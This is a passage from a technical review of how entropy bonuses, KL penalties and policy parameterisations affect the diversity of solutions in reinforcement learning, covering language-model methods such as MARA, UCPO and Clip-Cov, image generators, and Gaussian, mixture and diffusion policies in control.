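| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The scores improved, but the evidence for greater variety is weak. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so they don't distinguish the reverse-KL version from GRPO, and the forward-KL version is ahead by less than two standard errors. The average difference in meaning between answers was no higher than under GRPO and stayed below its level before training.

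In drug design, MARA replaced the rewards in REINVENT, with a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations. The number of unique molecules above a threshold of 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834, and above 0.85 from 1,614 to 1,796. On the version of the task that allowed only certain reactions, the counts rose from 5,433 to 5,635 and from 1,098 to 1,235. These gains of 4% to 12% depend on the settings. When the researchers doubled sigma, which sets the strength of the reward relative to the pretrained model, MARA found fewer molecules than REINVENT in three of the four comparisons. The number of structurally distinct groups did not clearly increase either.

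MARA's target also has a drawback for language models. It gives every text above the threshold the same probability, so a correct answer in strange or broken prose is as likely as a fluent one. Engineers use KL penalties partly to keep text fluent, and MARA removes that effect for every output above the threshold. An answer that can be worded in more ways also gets more total probability.

### Outcomes with more paths get more probability

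Maximum-entropy learning has the same problem whenever several action sequences lead to one outcome. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the entropies of the successive choices add up to the entropy of the whole path. The optimum therefore gives each path a probability proportional to exp(R/α). If n(o) paths lead to outcome o, the probability of the outcome is

p(o) ∝ n(o) exp(R(o)/α)

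If the logarithm of the reward replaces R and the temperature is 1, this becomes the n(x)·R(x) bias that GFlowNets avoid, as *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) points out, where n(x) is the number of paths to outcome x. The bias comes from the reference, because a uniform distribution over paths gives each outcome a probability proportional to its number of paths.

The rule does no harm when every outcome has exactly one path. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) reports that earlier researchers believed maximum-entropy learning and GFlowNets agreed only in this case. A language model writes one token at a time from left to right, so each text has one path, but a final answer can have many because different texts can end in it.

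*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) describes a way to correct the rewards. For each state, the engineer chooses a probability distribution over the states that could have come before it. At each step, the learner receives an extra reward equal to α times the logarithm of the probability assigned to the state it just left. The weights of all the paths to an outcome then add up to exp(R/α), however many paths there are.

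### The experiment with 35 and 7 paths

The grid experiment in which Sinha and colleagues saw a policy drop one of two equally rewarded outcomes is a test of the rule. With 35 paths to outcome A and 7 to outcome B, the maximum-entropy optimum puts 35/42, or 83%, of its probability on A and 17% on B. This holds at any temperature, because the equal rewards cancel. However, GRPO with entropy regularisation ended with nearly 100% of its samples at A.

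Path counting can therefore explain why A was favoured, but not why B disappeared. Part of the gap may come from the algorithm, because GRPO normally uses the simpler entropy bonus rather than the maximum-entropy objective that leads to 83%.

The weight of the entropy term, α, also matters, and the paper does not give it for this test. Using all 42 paths equally earns an entropy reward of α log 42, or 3.74α, while using only the 35 paths to A earns 3.56α. If α is 0.01, the difference is less than 0.002, compared with a reward of 1. That may be too little to stop the drift between tied outcomes, which favours A from the start because random exploration is likely to find it more often.

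Even a strong incentive would not have split the policy equally between A and B. A policy that reaches A and B equally often, and varies its paths as much as possible, earns 3.44α. The maximum-entropy objective therefore ranks it below a policy that never reaches B.

IPS-GRPO, also with entropy regularisation, kept outcomes A and B at similar frequencies throughout training, but it still converged on a few of the paths to each outcome.

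### Can the target explain collapse in practice?

When answers are marked only right or wrong, the target is less concentrated than GX-Chen and colleagues' title suggests. Dymetman proves that as β falls to zero, the target approaches what he calls the filtered model. This is the distribution you get by sampling from the original model and discarding every wrong answer, so its correct answers are exactly as varied as the original model's.

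The target also never gives a correct answer a lower probability than the original model did. A policy that reached the target would therefore have a Pass@K at least as high as the original model's on every training question, for every K. Yet several studies have found that Pass@K for large K falls below the original model's after training. If this happens on the training questions, the policy must have failed to reach the target.

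GX-Chen and colleagues' own test, in which the numbers 1 and 2 earned the same reward, supports the same conclusion. With equal rewards, the target keeps the original model's balance between the two numbers. The original model preferred 1, so the target favours 1 in every run. The runs instead collapsed onto a single number, usually 1 but sometimes 2.

A weak incentive may again be the reason. In the example with methods A and B, the filtered model scores higher than a policy that uses only A, but only by 0.06β. At β = 0.001, that is less than one ten-thousandth of the reward for a correct answer. MARA's incentive is similarly weak at this setting, since it would raise B's reward only from 1 to 1.0027.

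### A model that cannot represent its target

Dymetman blames a different obstacle, that a model may be unable to represent the filtered model. A model can easily memorise one correct answer token by token, but to produce all correct answers in the right proportions, it must coordinate its probabilities at every branching point. When the model cannot represent the target, a small β makes accuracy outweigh everything else, and the most accurate policies available tend to be concentrated.

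Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 possible sequences correct. The policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, so the third token cannot depend directly on the first. He trained the model with exact gradients at several values of β, starting from a version that was correct about 35% of the time.

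| β | Share of the sequence 0,0,0 | Effective number of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 12.4 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 99.3% | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 1.0 |

The filtered model has an effective number of about 7. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on 0,0,0, 1,1,1 and 2,2,2, which a bigram model can produce by copying the previous token. At lower values of β, the policy kept only 0,0,0.

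The bigram model's limits explain only part of this collapse. If the model is always correct, each middle token must determine the first and last, so it can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences. The model does not have to collapse further, to a single sequence. A policy that kept all three copying sequences in their original proportions would be just as accurate as one that always produced 0,0,0, and closer to the original model. It would therefore score higher at every β, but gradient ascent failed to find it.

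Dymetman compares the trained policies with the bigram model that minimises the forward KL from the filtered model. That bigram model covers the correct sequences much better than the policies do, but only 39% of its output is correct. For a model this limited, broad coverage conflicts with accuracy whichever divergence the engineer chooses.

He also removed the limitation by letting the third token depend on both earlier ones. The policy could then represent the filtered model exactly, but training at a small β still collapsed. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially, so the final policy depended on where training started as well as on the target.

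## Whether step-by-step randomness produces distinct solutions

Entropy bonuses reward randomness in individual choices, which may or may not produce different finished solutions. Researchers have tested this most often on language models, and more recently on image generators.

### Why Pass@1 can rise while Pass@K falls

If a model solves a question with probability s on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in K attempts is

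1 − (1 − s)^K

Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct, averaged over all questions. For large K, this chance is already close to 1 on any question the model solves fairly often, so raising the single-attempt success rate s on those questions adds almost nothing. On questions where s is small, a slight change in s has a large effect on the chance of solving them.

Suppose a model solves an easier question on 30% of attempts and a harder one on 2%. After training, it solves the easier one on 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while Pass@64 falls from 86% to 50%. This would happen if each question needed a different method and training left the model with only the method for the easier one.

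Wu and colleagues looked for such losses by checking whether a model solved each question at least once, before and after reinforcement learning, usually in a thousand or more attempts. The second version of ProRL gained 48 questions and lost 175. Every model they tested, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, lost more questions in total than it gained. The larger models lost few, though. One 14-billion-parameter model lost 23 questions, gained 8 and kept 99% of those it could solve before.

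The losses can build up during training. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps with DAPO, a widely used refinement of GRPO. The share of OlympiadBench competition problems it could solve within 256 attempts (Pass@256) fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. They also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems, one with DAPO and the other by imitating written solutions. On the Minerva benchmark, the DAPO copy solved more problems on the first attempt, 40.8% compared with 36.0%. Within 256 attempts, it solved 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for the imitation copy and 63.2% for the model before training.

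These counts partly reflect luck, because the benchmarks often check only the final answer. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that varies its guesses may hit the right number in 8,192 attempts without a valid argument. On AIME 2024, ProRL's Pass@8192 was ten points below the original model's, a difference of only three problems out of 30.

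### Token entropy is a poor guide to answer entropy

As the opening section described, token entropy rose in ProRL and DAPO-32B while answer entropy fell. Wu and colleagues also compared two models trained from the same starting point. Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B (0.16 against 0.23) but higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50), and the order was the same on all five benchmarks. But when *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) compared two versions of one algorithm, the version with higher token entropy also had higher answer entropy.

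Token-level randomness is only weakly linked to the variety of solutions. Suppose a model picks one of two methods with equal probability, then writes a 500-token solution in which each token has an entropy of 0.3 nats. The choice of method contributes 0.69 nats to the entropy of the whole text, and the wording contributes 150. If the model dropped one method, its average token entropy would fall by only 0.0014 nats. Slightly more varied wording would offset this and earn the same entropy bonus.

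*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) tracked token entropy while a 14-billion-parameter model was trained with DAPO. Entropy changed most for tokens that were already uncertain, and the most uncertain ones tended to become more so. At the end of training, the most uncertain fifth of tokens still overlapped by more than 86% with the original model's. Average entropy can therefore rise because a model becomes more uncertain at the same points in its text.

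Lower answer entropy is not always a sign of learning either. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question and found that answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, even on questions the original model almost never solved. On the harder questions, training often concentrated the model's responses on a wrong answer.

High token entropy also doesn't guarantee a better method. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained models to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Token entropy dropped sharply in the model rewarded only for its answer, and stayed higher in the model also rewarded for format. Both reached similar accuracy, apparently with similar shortcuts. Nearly all of the higher-entropy model's responses contained Python code, but the model did not work through the code to get its answer.

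### Why token entropy falls during training

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the standard account of entropy decay. For a softmax policy with a separate logit for each action, they show that one small step of the natural gradient changes the entropy by about

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a|s), A(s,a))

Here η is the learning rate, and the covariance is positive when more likely actions tend to have higher advantages. For the ordinary gradient, π(a|s)·A(s,a) replaces A(s,a). Entropy falls when training reinforces actions the policy already makes likely, and rises when it reinforces good actions that the policy rarely takes.

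For the robot that goes left 50% of the time, right 30% and into the dead end 20%, the covariance is 0.12, so entropy falls. If the robot instead entered the dead end 60% of the time and took each good route 20% of the time, the covariance would be −0.26, and entropy would rise at first as the good routes became more common.

In Cui and colleagues' test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance stayed positive throughout training. They also trained 11 models from four families without any entropy or KL term. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Accuracy R and entropy H closely followed a simple curve:

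R = −a·exp(H) + b

With a and b fitted to the first 36 steps of a run, the curve predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps to within about one percentage point. It also implies that accuracy can rise no higher than b − a, the value it reaches when entropy falls to zero. Cui and colleagues note that other training set-ups have shown different patterns, so the curve does not apply in every case.

Their formula does not distinguish ordinary learning from lost variety. With exact natural gradients, the robot's entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.66 even though the robot keeps both routes. Most of a language model's early fall in entropy could likewise come from dropping wrong answers.

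Clipping may also cause part of the fall in entropy. PPO and GRPO use it to remove the incentive to move a token's probability beyond set limits during an update. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses training with random rewards and proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. Entropy can therefore fall even when no answer is better than any other.

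### What plain entropy and KL terms did

Cui and colleagues tested an ordinary entropy bonus at four weights. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely changed the entropy, while 0.01 made it explode. A weight of 0.005 held it steady, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. A KL penalty towards the original model also stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy.

They then targeted the few tokens that drive the decay. For each token, they multiplied its log-probability minus the average by its advantage minus the average. In the first step of training, this product averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Their Clip-Cov method removes a small random share of the tokens with high products from the update, while KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest products.

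A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8% accuracy over seven benchmarks with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. The gains were about two points on a 7-billion-parameter model. KL-Cov also kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO did late in training. These results suggest that targeted control helps models learn more, but they measure accuracy on single attempts, so they don't show that the models kept more ways of solving a problem.

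In a later comparison, Yu and colleagues found no consistent relation between entropy and performance. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy among their 3-billion-parameter models, and KL-Cov had the best among their 7-billion-parameter models. A method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method. At 7 billion parameters, Clip-Cov's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as responses reached the length limit without giving an answer.

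### How a global entropy bonus leaks onto wrong answers

In the toy problem with 20 outputs, stronger entropy bonuses put more probability on wrong answers. The leak can be far larger when wrong outputs vastly outnumber correct ones. Suppose a question has C correct outputs with reward 1 and W wrong outputs with reward 0. At temperature α, the optimal policy gives each correct output exp(1/α) times the probability of each wrong one. The total probability of a wrong output is therefore

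W / (W + C·exp(1/α))

With C = 10 correct outputs and W = 1,000,000 wrong ones, the probability of a wrong output is 82% at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.02% at 0.05. Correct and wrong outputs are equally likely at a temperature of 1/ln(W/C), or about 0.087. A small change in temperature can therefore move the policy from mostly wrong to nearly always right.

The safe temperature also falls as the number of wrong outputs grows. If only one possible text in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ were correct, the temperature would have to be below about 0.0004. This doesn't predict the error rate of real training, which starts from a model that already avoids most nonsense and stops long before the optimum. But *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) uses a different argument to reach the similar conclusion that an ordinary entropy bonus can fail to help when the space of responses is huge and good ones are rare.

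Lochab and colleagues overlook part of this leak in one of their theorems. They call a policy uniform-correct if it never gives a wrong output and chooses evenly among the correct ones. The theorem states that this policy is optimal under an entropy bonus at every temperature below some positive threshold. But by the formula above, wrong outputs keep some probability at any positive temperature, so the optimal policy only approaches the uniform-correct one as the temperature falls to zero.

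The proof wrongly assumes that moving a small probability ε between outputs changes the entropy by at most a constant times ε. Moving it to an output with zero probability raises the entropy by roughly ε·log(1/ε), which exceeds any fixed multiple of ε once ε is small enough. Giving a wrong output a small enough probability therefore always adds more through the entropy bonus than it loses in reward. At low temperatures the error has little practical effect, as the 0.02% figure shows.

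Lochab and colleagues point out a second problem, which is specific to GRPO. When every sampled answer to a question is correct, all the advantages are zero, so only the entropy bonus changes the policy. The bonus then moves some probability to wrong answers. This happens most often on easy questions.

### Image models with constant entropy and falling variety

In some image generators, step-by-step randomness is unrelated to variety. A flow model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over many small steps. In the version used for reinforcement learning, a network computes the average next image at each step, and the program adds noise of a preset strength. The possible next images therefore follow a bell curve with a fixed width, and training moves only its centre. Because the entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width, the entropy of every step stays the same whatever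 the model learns.

In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.dev, an open image generator, with a version of GRPO called Flow-GRPO, and generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. They used features from two image-recognition networks, DINO and CLIP, to estimate the effective number of distinct finished images per prompt. PickScore, which predicts which images people prefer, was also the training reward.

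| | PickScore | Distinct images (DINO) | Distinct images (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.226 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| With an ordinary entropy bonus | 0.240 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| With perceptual entropy | 0.235 | 6.4 | 6.7 |

Flow-GRPO removed almost half of the distinct images, as measured by DINO, although the entropy of the steps did not change. Different sequences of noise led to similar pictures, so outcome variety fell while path variety stayed constant. As expected, the ordinary entropy bonus did not help, because the entropy of the steps is fixed and training cannot raise it.

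Tan and colleagues' remedy, perceptual entropy, rewards a random step for moving the image far from its expected position in the feature space of a recognition network. It measures visible change rather than true entropy. Training with it made the images more varied than before training, but reduced the improvement in PickScore by almost half. A lower weight on this reward kept the score higher but increased variety less.

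### Evening out only the correct answers

Lochab and colleagues respond to the leak with a method called Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO). Let Z be the total probability of a correct answer, q the policy's distribution among correct answers, and u an even distribution over them. UCPO maximises

log Z − τ KL(u ‖ q)

The first term rewards correctness. The second penalises an uneven split among correct answers and does not involve wrong answers. Neither term can be positive, and both are zero only for the uniform-correct policy, so that policy is the unique optimum for any positive τ. GX-Chen and colleagues' MARA is also designed to produce an even split, but by raising the rewards of rare good answers.

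In practice, UCPO changes only how GRPO divides its reinforcement among the correct answers in a group. If the group contains n correct answers, answer i receives the advantage n·A⁺·w_i, where A⁺ is the advantage GRPO would give to each of them and

w_i = (1 − τ)/n + τ·(1/q̂_i) / Σ_j (1/q̂_j)

Here q̂_i is the answer's probability under the model divided by the total probability of the group's correct answers. Suppose three correct answers have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and τ is 0.2, one of the settings Lochab and colleagues used. Their advantages become 0.87, 0.93 and 1.20 times A⁺. The total stays at three times A⁺, so the method only shifts reinforcement from common correct answers to rare ones.

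The formula measures rarity by the probability of the whole text, while the theory is about groups of answers that share a strategy. So a long or oddly worded version of the usual method also counts as rare. The probabilities of two long texts can easily differ by a factor of a billion, and the less likely one would then get almost all of the extra weight.

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average Pass@1 and Pass@64, in per cent. "Entropy in the advantage" is an earlier method that gives extra reinforcement to uncertain tokens.

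| | GRPO | Plain entropy bonus | Entropy in the advantage | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 41.6 / 75.0 | 40.1 / 75.5 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 48.0 / 81.7 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 47.6 / 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 31.4 / 69.0 | 32.1 / 72.4 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO had the highest average Pass@64 for all three models. Its Pass@1 was two points lower than GRPO's for the smallest model and about the same for the other two. The paper's headline gain is 10 points in Pass@64 on AIME 2024, from 70% to 80% for the larger DeepSeek model. Qwen2.5-7B gained more, rising from 43.3% to 56.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to three and four problems.

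A more direct test measured what share of the mathematical expressions in a correct solution appeared in none of the model's other correct solutions. It was 0.182 for GRPO, 0.154 for the plain entropy bonus and 0.215 for UCPO. The plain bonus therefore made correct solutions more alike than GRPO did, though it slightly raised Pass@64. The measure is imperfect because a model can write the same argument with different equations.

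### Training on the original model's answers

DPH-RL, the method in *The Choice of Divergence*, can use either the forward-KL penalty or one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. DPH-RL can compute either penalty from answers that the original model wrote before training, so it keeps training the policy on those answers, including ones the policy has nearly stopped producing. The method improved both Pass@1 and Pass@K and reduced forgetting on other kinds of task.

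In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model until its AIME 2024 accuracy peaked, then continued training with that best version as the reference for the usual reverse-KL penalty. Without the penalty, accuracy began to fall. Penalty weights of up to 0.1 only delayed the fall, while a weight of 1 prevented it but stopped further learning. Higher weights reduced the reverse KL sharply but the forward KL much less, which suggests that the penalty did not stop the policy from giving too little probability to some of the reference's answers.

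Huang and colleagues' remedy adds one correct answer from the reference to every group of samples. This stabilised training, which supports the idea behind DPH-RL that a model retains old solutions better when it keeps training on them. However, they judged the remedy by average accuracy, which reveals little about how many methods the model kept.

*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies the instructions instead. For each question, it randomly picks one of 13 or more prompt templates, such as one with an instruction to check the work, and rewards the model for following it. This resembles the one-toss robot, because a single random draw at the start affects the whole solution. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 42.6% for GRPO and 44.1% for DAPO. Without the rewards for following the template, the model did not follow the instructions and training broke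 down early. The experiment shows that a model can learn several formats at once, though solutions in different formats may still use the same argument.

### The case for targeted entropy control

Defenders of entropy bonuses argue that the failures come from applying a fixed bonus to every token. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) instead adjusts the bonus's weight automatically, much as soft actor-critic does. It sets a target entropy based on the model's initial entropy and weights each question by its difficulty for the current model. The paper reports consistently better Pass@1 and Pass@K than strong alternatives on mathematics benchmarks.

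*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* keeps the entropy bonus but computes it over a reduced set of tokens, so the bonus doesn't reward spreading probability over the rest of the vocabulary. This is like lowering W, the number of wrong outputs, in the formula for the leak. The method also adjusts the bonus's weight during training, and it outperformed the alternatives on several benchmarks.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner account of training a language-model agent, reports that Clip-Cov worked after several other attempts to control entropy failed. Entropy then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64, and accuracy on simpler questions improved. But Clip-Cov broke down in Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter run, so its stability seems to depend on the set-up.

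The strongest evidence that such methods can raise Pass@K comes from Lochab and colleagues' own comparison. Adding entropy to the advantage raised average Pass@64 over GRPO by 0.7, 3.4 and 4.0 points for the three models, but lowered Pass@1 by one to two points. On AIME 2024, this method tied with UCPO for the larger DeepSeek model and beat it for Qwen2.5-7B, by 60.0% to 56.7%. But its correct solutions were no more varied than GRPO's. The fraction of unique expressions in them was 0.181, compared with 0.182 for GRPO. At least by this measure, the added randomness helped the models solve more questions without giving them more ways to solve each one.

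## Whether the policy network can represent two separate good actions

According to maximum-entropy theory, the best policy has a peak at every good action. A policy network can match it only if it can represent a distribution with several peaks. In robotics and other tasks with continuous actions, soft actor-critic normally uses a Gaussian, which has one peak. Some of the collapse that researchers blame on the objective may therefore come from using a policy with only one peak.

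### Steering round a post

A car is heading for a post. A steering angle of −1 passes it cleanly on the left, an angle of 1 passes it cleanly on the right, and an angle of 0 hits it. Let the value of angle a be

Q(a) = −(|a| − 1)²

Both good angles are then worth 0, and driving straight is worth −1. The soft-optimal policy π*, proportional to exp(Q/α), has two equal peaks, one at each good angle.

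Soft actor-critic trains the Gaussian π to minimise KL(π ‖ π*). This divergence is large if π often picks actions that π* almost never picks, but missing one of two equal, well-separated peaks adds only log 2, or about 0.69. The table compares a Gaussian near one good angle with a Gaussian centred on the post, each with its best width.

| Temperature | Centre of the Gaussian | Standard deviation | KL divergence from π* | Angles between −0.5 and 0.5 |
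|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | One good angle | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1% |
| 0.1 | The post | 0.86 | 2.52 | 44% |
| 0.3 | One good angle | 0.41 | 0.68 | 12% |
| 0.3 | The post | 0.95 | 0.58 | 40% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the best Gaussian covers only one peak. Above about 0.27, the best Gaussian is wide and centred on the post. At a temperature of 0.3, this Gaussian steers between −0.5 and 0.5 on 40% of attempts, compared with 9% for π*. Soft actor-critic policies are usually tested using their mean action, which here is 0 and would drive the car straight into the post.

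In this example, the centred Gaussian is a local optimum at every temperature, even low ones, because no small change in its mean or width improves its score. Training that starts with a wide policy near the centre can therefore stay there, even when a Gaussian on one side would score better.

### Why the entropy term cannot add a peak

The entropy of a Gaussian is

H = ½ log(2πeσ²)

The mean does not appear in this formula, so a higher temperature can only reward a single Gaussian for having a larger standard deviation σ.

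A policy with two peaks can be as random as a policy with one while losing less reward to imprecision. Two well-separated peaks, each half as wide as a single Gaussian, together have the same entropy as that Gaussian. In the steering example, imprecision reduces the reward by σ² on average, which is 0.05 for one peak with a σ of 0.22 and 0.0125 for two peaks half as wide. In *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic*, He, Neumann and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if a policy has to keep a minimum entropy, the best mixture of several Gaussians achieves at least as much return as the best single one.

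The one exception to the single peak arises when Gaussian samples are squashed to keep actions within their limits. Soft actor-critic does this with the tanh function, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Ageev, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *DEFlow* that the distribution has one peak before this step. Afterwards, a wide Gaussian can pile up at both limits. With a mean of 0 and a σ of 3, 62% of the squashed actions are above 0.9 or below −0.9. A squashed Gaussian can therefore favour both full left and full right, but it represents two good angles poorly if they are less extreme. If its peaks are at −0.5 and 0.5, the density midway between them is only about 1% lower than at the peaks.

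### A Gaussian that stays at zero

*Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Balim and Li, 2026) analyses a case in which a single Gaussian prevents an agent from finding the best action. The agent first picks any number a, and its immediate reward is −10a² plus two narrow bumps of height 2.7, centred at −0.5 and 0.5. Picking 0 earns 0, the top of either bump earns about 0.2, and the numbers in between earn less than 0. An action near −0.5 also has up to a 0.5% chance of reaching a goal state with a reward of 20,000. After discounting, −0.5 is worth about 10, which makes it by far the best action.

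Each update multiplies the old policy by exp(0.01·Q). This is the natural gradient from the earlier section on update rules, without an entropy term. Zhang and colleagues compared an unrestricted policy, which keeps the result exactly, with one that replaces the result with the closest Gaussian.

After 20 rounds of training, both policies were centred on 0, because neither had enough samples near the bumps. After 100 rounds, the unrestricted policy had peaks near both −0.5 and 0.5, while the Gaussian was still centred on 0 and getting narrower. By round 150, the unrestricted policy had found the goal state and settled on −0.5, while the Gaussian was still centred on 0. The second peak helped the agent explore, and its disappearance is correct here because −0.5 is the better action.

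Their theorem shows that the Gaussian gets stuck if its mean is exactly 0, the agent has not yet reached the goal state, and the agent's value estimates are accurate for the immediate reward. With batches of 32 steps, each update then leaves the mean at 0 and raises 1/σ² by at least 0.128. If the variance starts at 0.1, the chance of ever reaching the goal state is at most 45%, and after 1,000 updates σ is at most 0.085, which puts −0.5 almost six standard deviations from the mean.

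The mean stays at 0 because the two symmetric bumps pull it equally in opposite directions. The theorem does not cover a policy that starts off centre, so it shows that a Gaussian can fail in this way but not how often it does in ordinary tasks.

In the version with n agents, each agent faces its own copy of the choice, and the team reaches the best state only if all of them succeed at once. The chance of ever reaching it is at most 0.45ⁿ, which is 20% for two agents and less than 2% for five. In a training run with two agents, the return of the Gaussian policies stayed near zero throughout, while the unrestricted policies came close to the best possible return. The bound falls with n because each agent has to succeed on its own, not because the agents have to agree on one of several conventions.

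For larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues replaced the unrestricted policy with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action over many small steps. On a StarCraft combat task, the diffusion policies reached about the maximum return of 2, while the same algorithm with Gaussian policies stopped at about 0.65. Only the type of policy differed, so this is good evidence that the type of policy can limit exploration.

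### Mixtures of Gaussians

The simplest way to allow several peaks is to add Gaussians together:

π(a|s) = Σ_k w_k N(a; μ_k, σ_k²)

The network outputs a weight w_k, a mean μ_k and a standard deviation σ_k for each Gaussian component of the mixture. According to He and colleagues, the first version of soft actor-critic used such mixtures, but later versions switched to a single Gaussian. They suspect the reason was that mixtures are harder to train. A program can calculate how a small change in the network shifts a sample from one Gaussian, but it cannot do this for the random choice between components. Their own method avoids that choice by drawing an action from every component and weighting the results by w_k.

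They tested this on a problem much like the steering example, with two reward peaks at −1 and 1. At low temperatures, the best single Gaussian was centred on one peak, but at temperatures of 0.26 and 0.3 it was centred between them. From 0.325 upwards there was no best Gaussian, because widening it further always raised the score. Between about 0.23 and 0.3, the best mixture earned more reward than the best Gaussian, because it covered both peaks and avoided the middle.

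However, training did not always find the best mixture. When He and colleagues started the optimisation from 100 random points at each temperature, it ended with a single peak more often at lower temperatures. They also prove that wherever training can stall for a single Gaussian, it can stall for a mixture whose components all coincide. A mixture can represent a second peak, but little pushes training towards one unless the entropy term is strong enough.

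On 57 simulated control tasks, mixtures of five Gaussians did about as well on average as single Gaussians. The mixtures were ahead by more than 20% on a few robot-arm tasks but hardly ever succeeded on two others.

The gains were clearer on three classic control problems whose rewards did not reflect progress towards the goal. In one of these, Mountain Car, an underpowered car must build up momentum to get out of a valley, and the agent has to decide which way to accelerate first. With this kind of reward, the critic's estimates often had several peaks, and the agent with the mixture policy kept trying both directions. When the reward instead rose as the car moved forward, the estimates were smoother and the policy soon had only one peak. This may explain the similar scores on the 57 tasks, since most of them have rewards that guide the agent.

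He and colleagues also tracked the components during training on the classic problems. The entropy of the weights fell but stayed above zero, and in most of the problems the components remained well apart, so the mixtures kept some variety. Using mixtures moderately increased training time, by 44% on a pendulum task and 32% on a running-robot task.

### From energy-based to diffusion and flow policies

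Soft Q-learning, the 2017 energy-based method that reached all four goals in an earlier example, trained one network to estimate the soft values and another to turn random noise into samples from exp(Q/α), so the number of peaks was not fixed in advance. The second network learned by Stein variational gradient descent, which moves samples towards high values while pushing them apart.

Tang and Agrawal (2018), in *Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning*, considered this procedure fairly complex. They instead trained flexible policies directly with a simple entropy bonus, and reported that these policies were robust and had several modes. One type of policy was a normalising flow, which turns noise into an action through a chain of reversible transformations, so the action's probability density can be calculated exactly. The other type could be almost any network, and they estimated its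 density by training a classifier to distinguish the policy's actions from uniformly random ones.

Most recent work uses diffusion or flow policies, which turn noise into an action step by step, so different noise samples can end at different peaks. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared a diffusion policy with a Gaussian at points midway between opposite goals. The Gaussian averaged the two directions and hardly moved, while the diffusion policy moved towards different goals on different attempts. According to the paper, this advantage shrinks when the best policy has only one peak.

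### Why their entropy is hard to compute

Soft actor-critic needs log π(a|s), the log-density of an action, in both the critic's target and the policy update. A Gaussian has a simple formula for it. Computing it for a flow policy requires tracking how much each step stretches or squeezes the noise and adding up the effects, which takes many calculations for every action.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Boosting Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via One-Step Flow Matching* that taking fewer, larger steps requires less computation but biases the result. Suppose a policy with a one-dimensional action squeezes the noise to half its width in a single step. The log-density then rises by log 2, or 0.69, but the usual one-step estimate is 0.5. If the policy squeezes the noise to a tenth of its width, the true rise is 2.30 and the estimate is 0.9. The one-step estimate would therefore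 greatly overstate the entropy of a policy with narrow peaks.

*Truncated Rectified Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with One-Step Sampling* (2026) describes a second difficulty. Training has to pass gradients back through every sampling step and can become unstable. Li and colleagues avoid this by drawing candidate actions and training the policy to imitate them, weighting each candidate by exp(Q/α). Their policy acts in a single step, but uses several steps when the critic needs a log-density.

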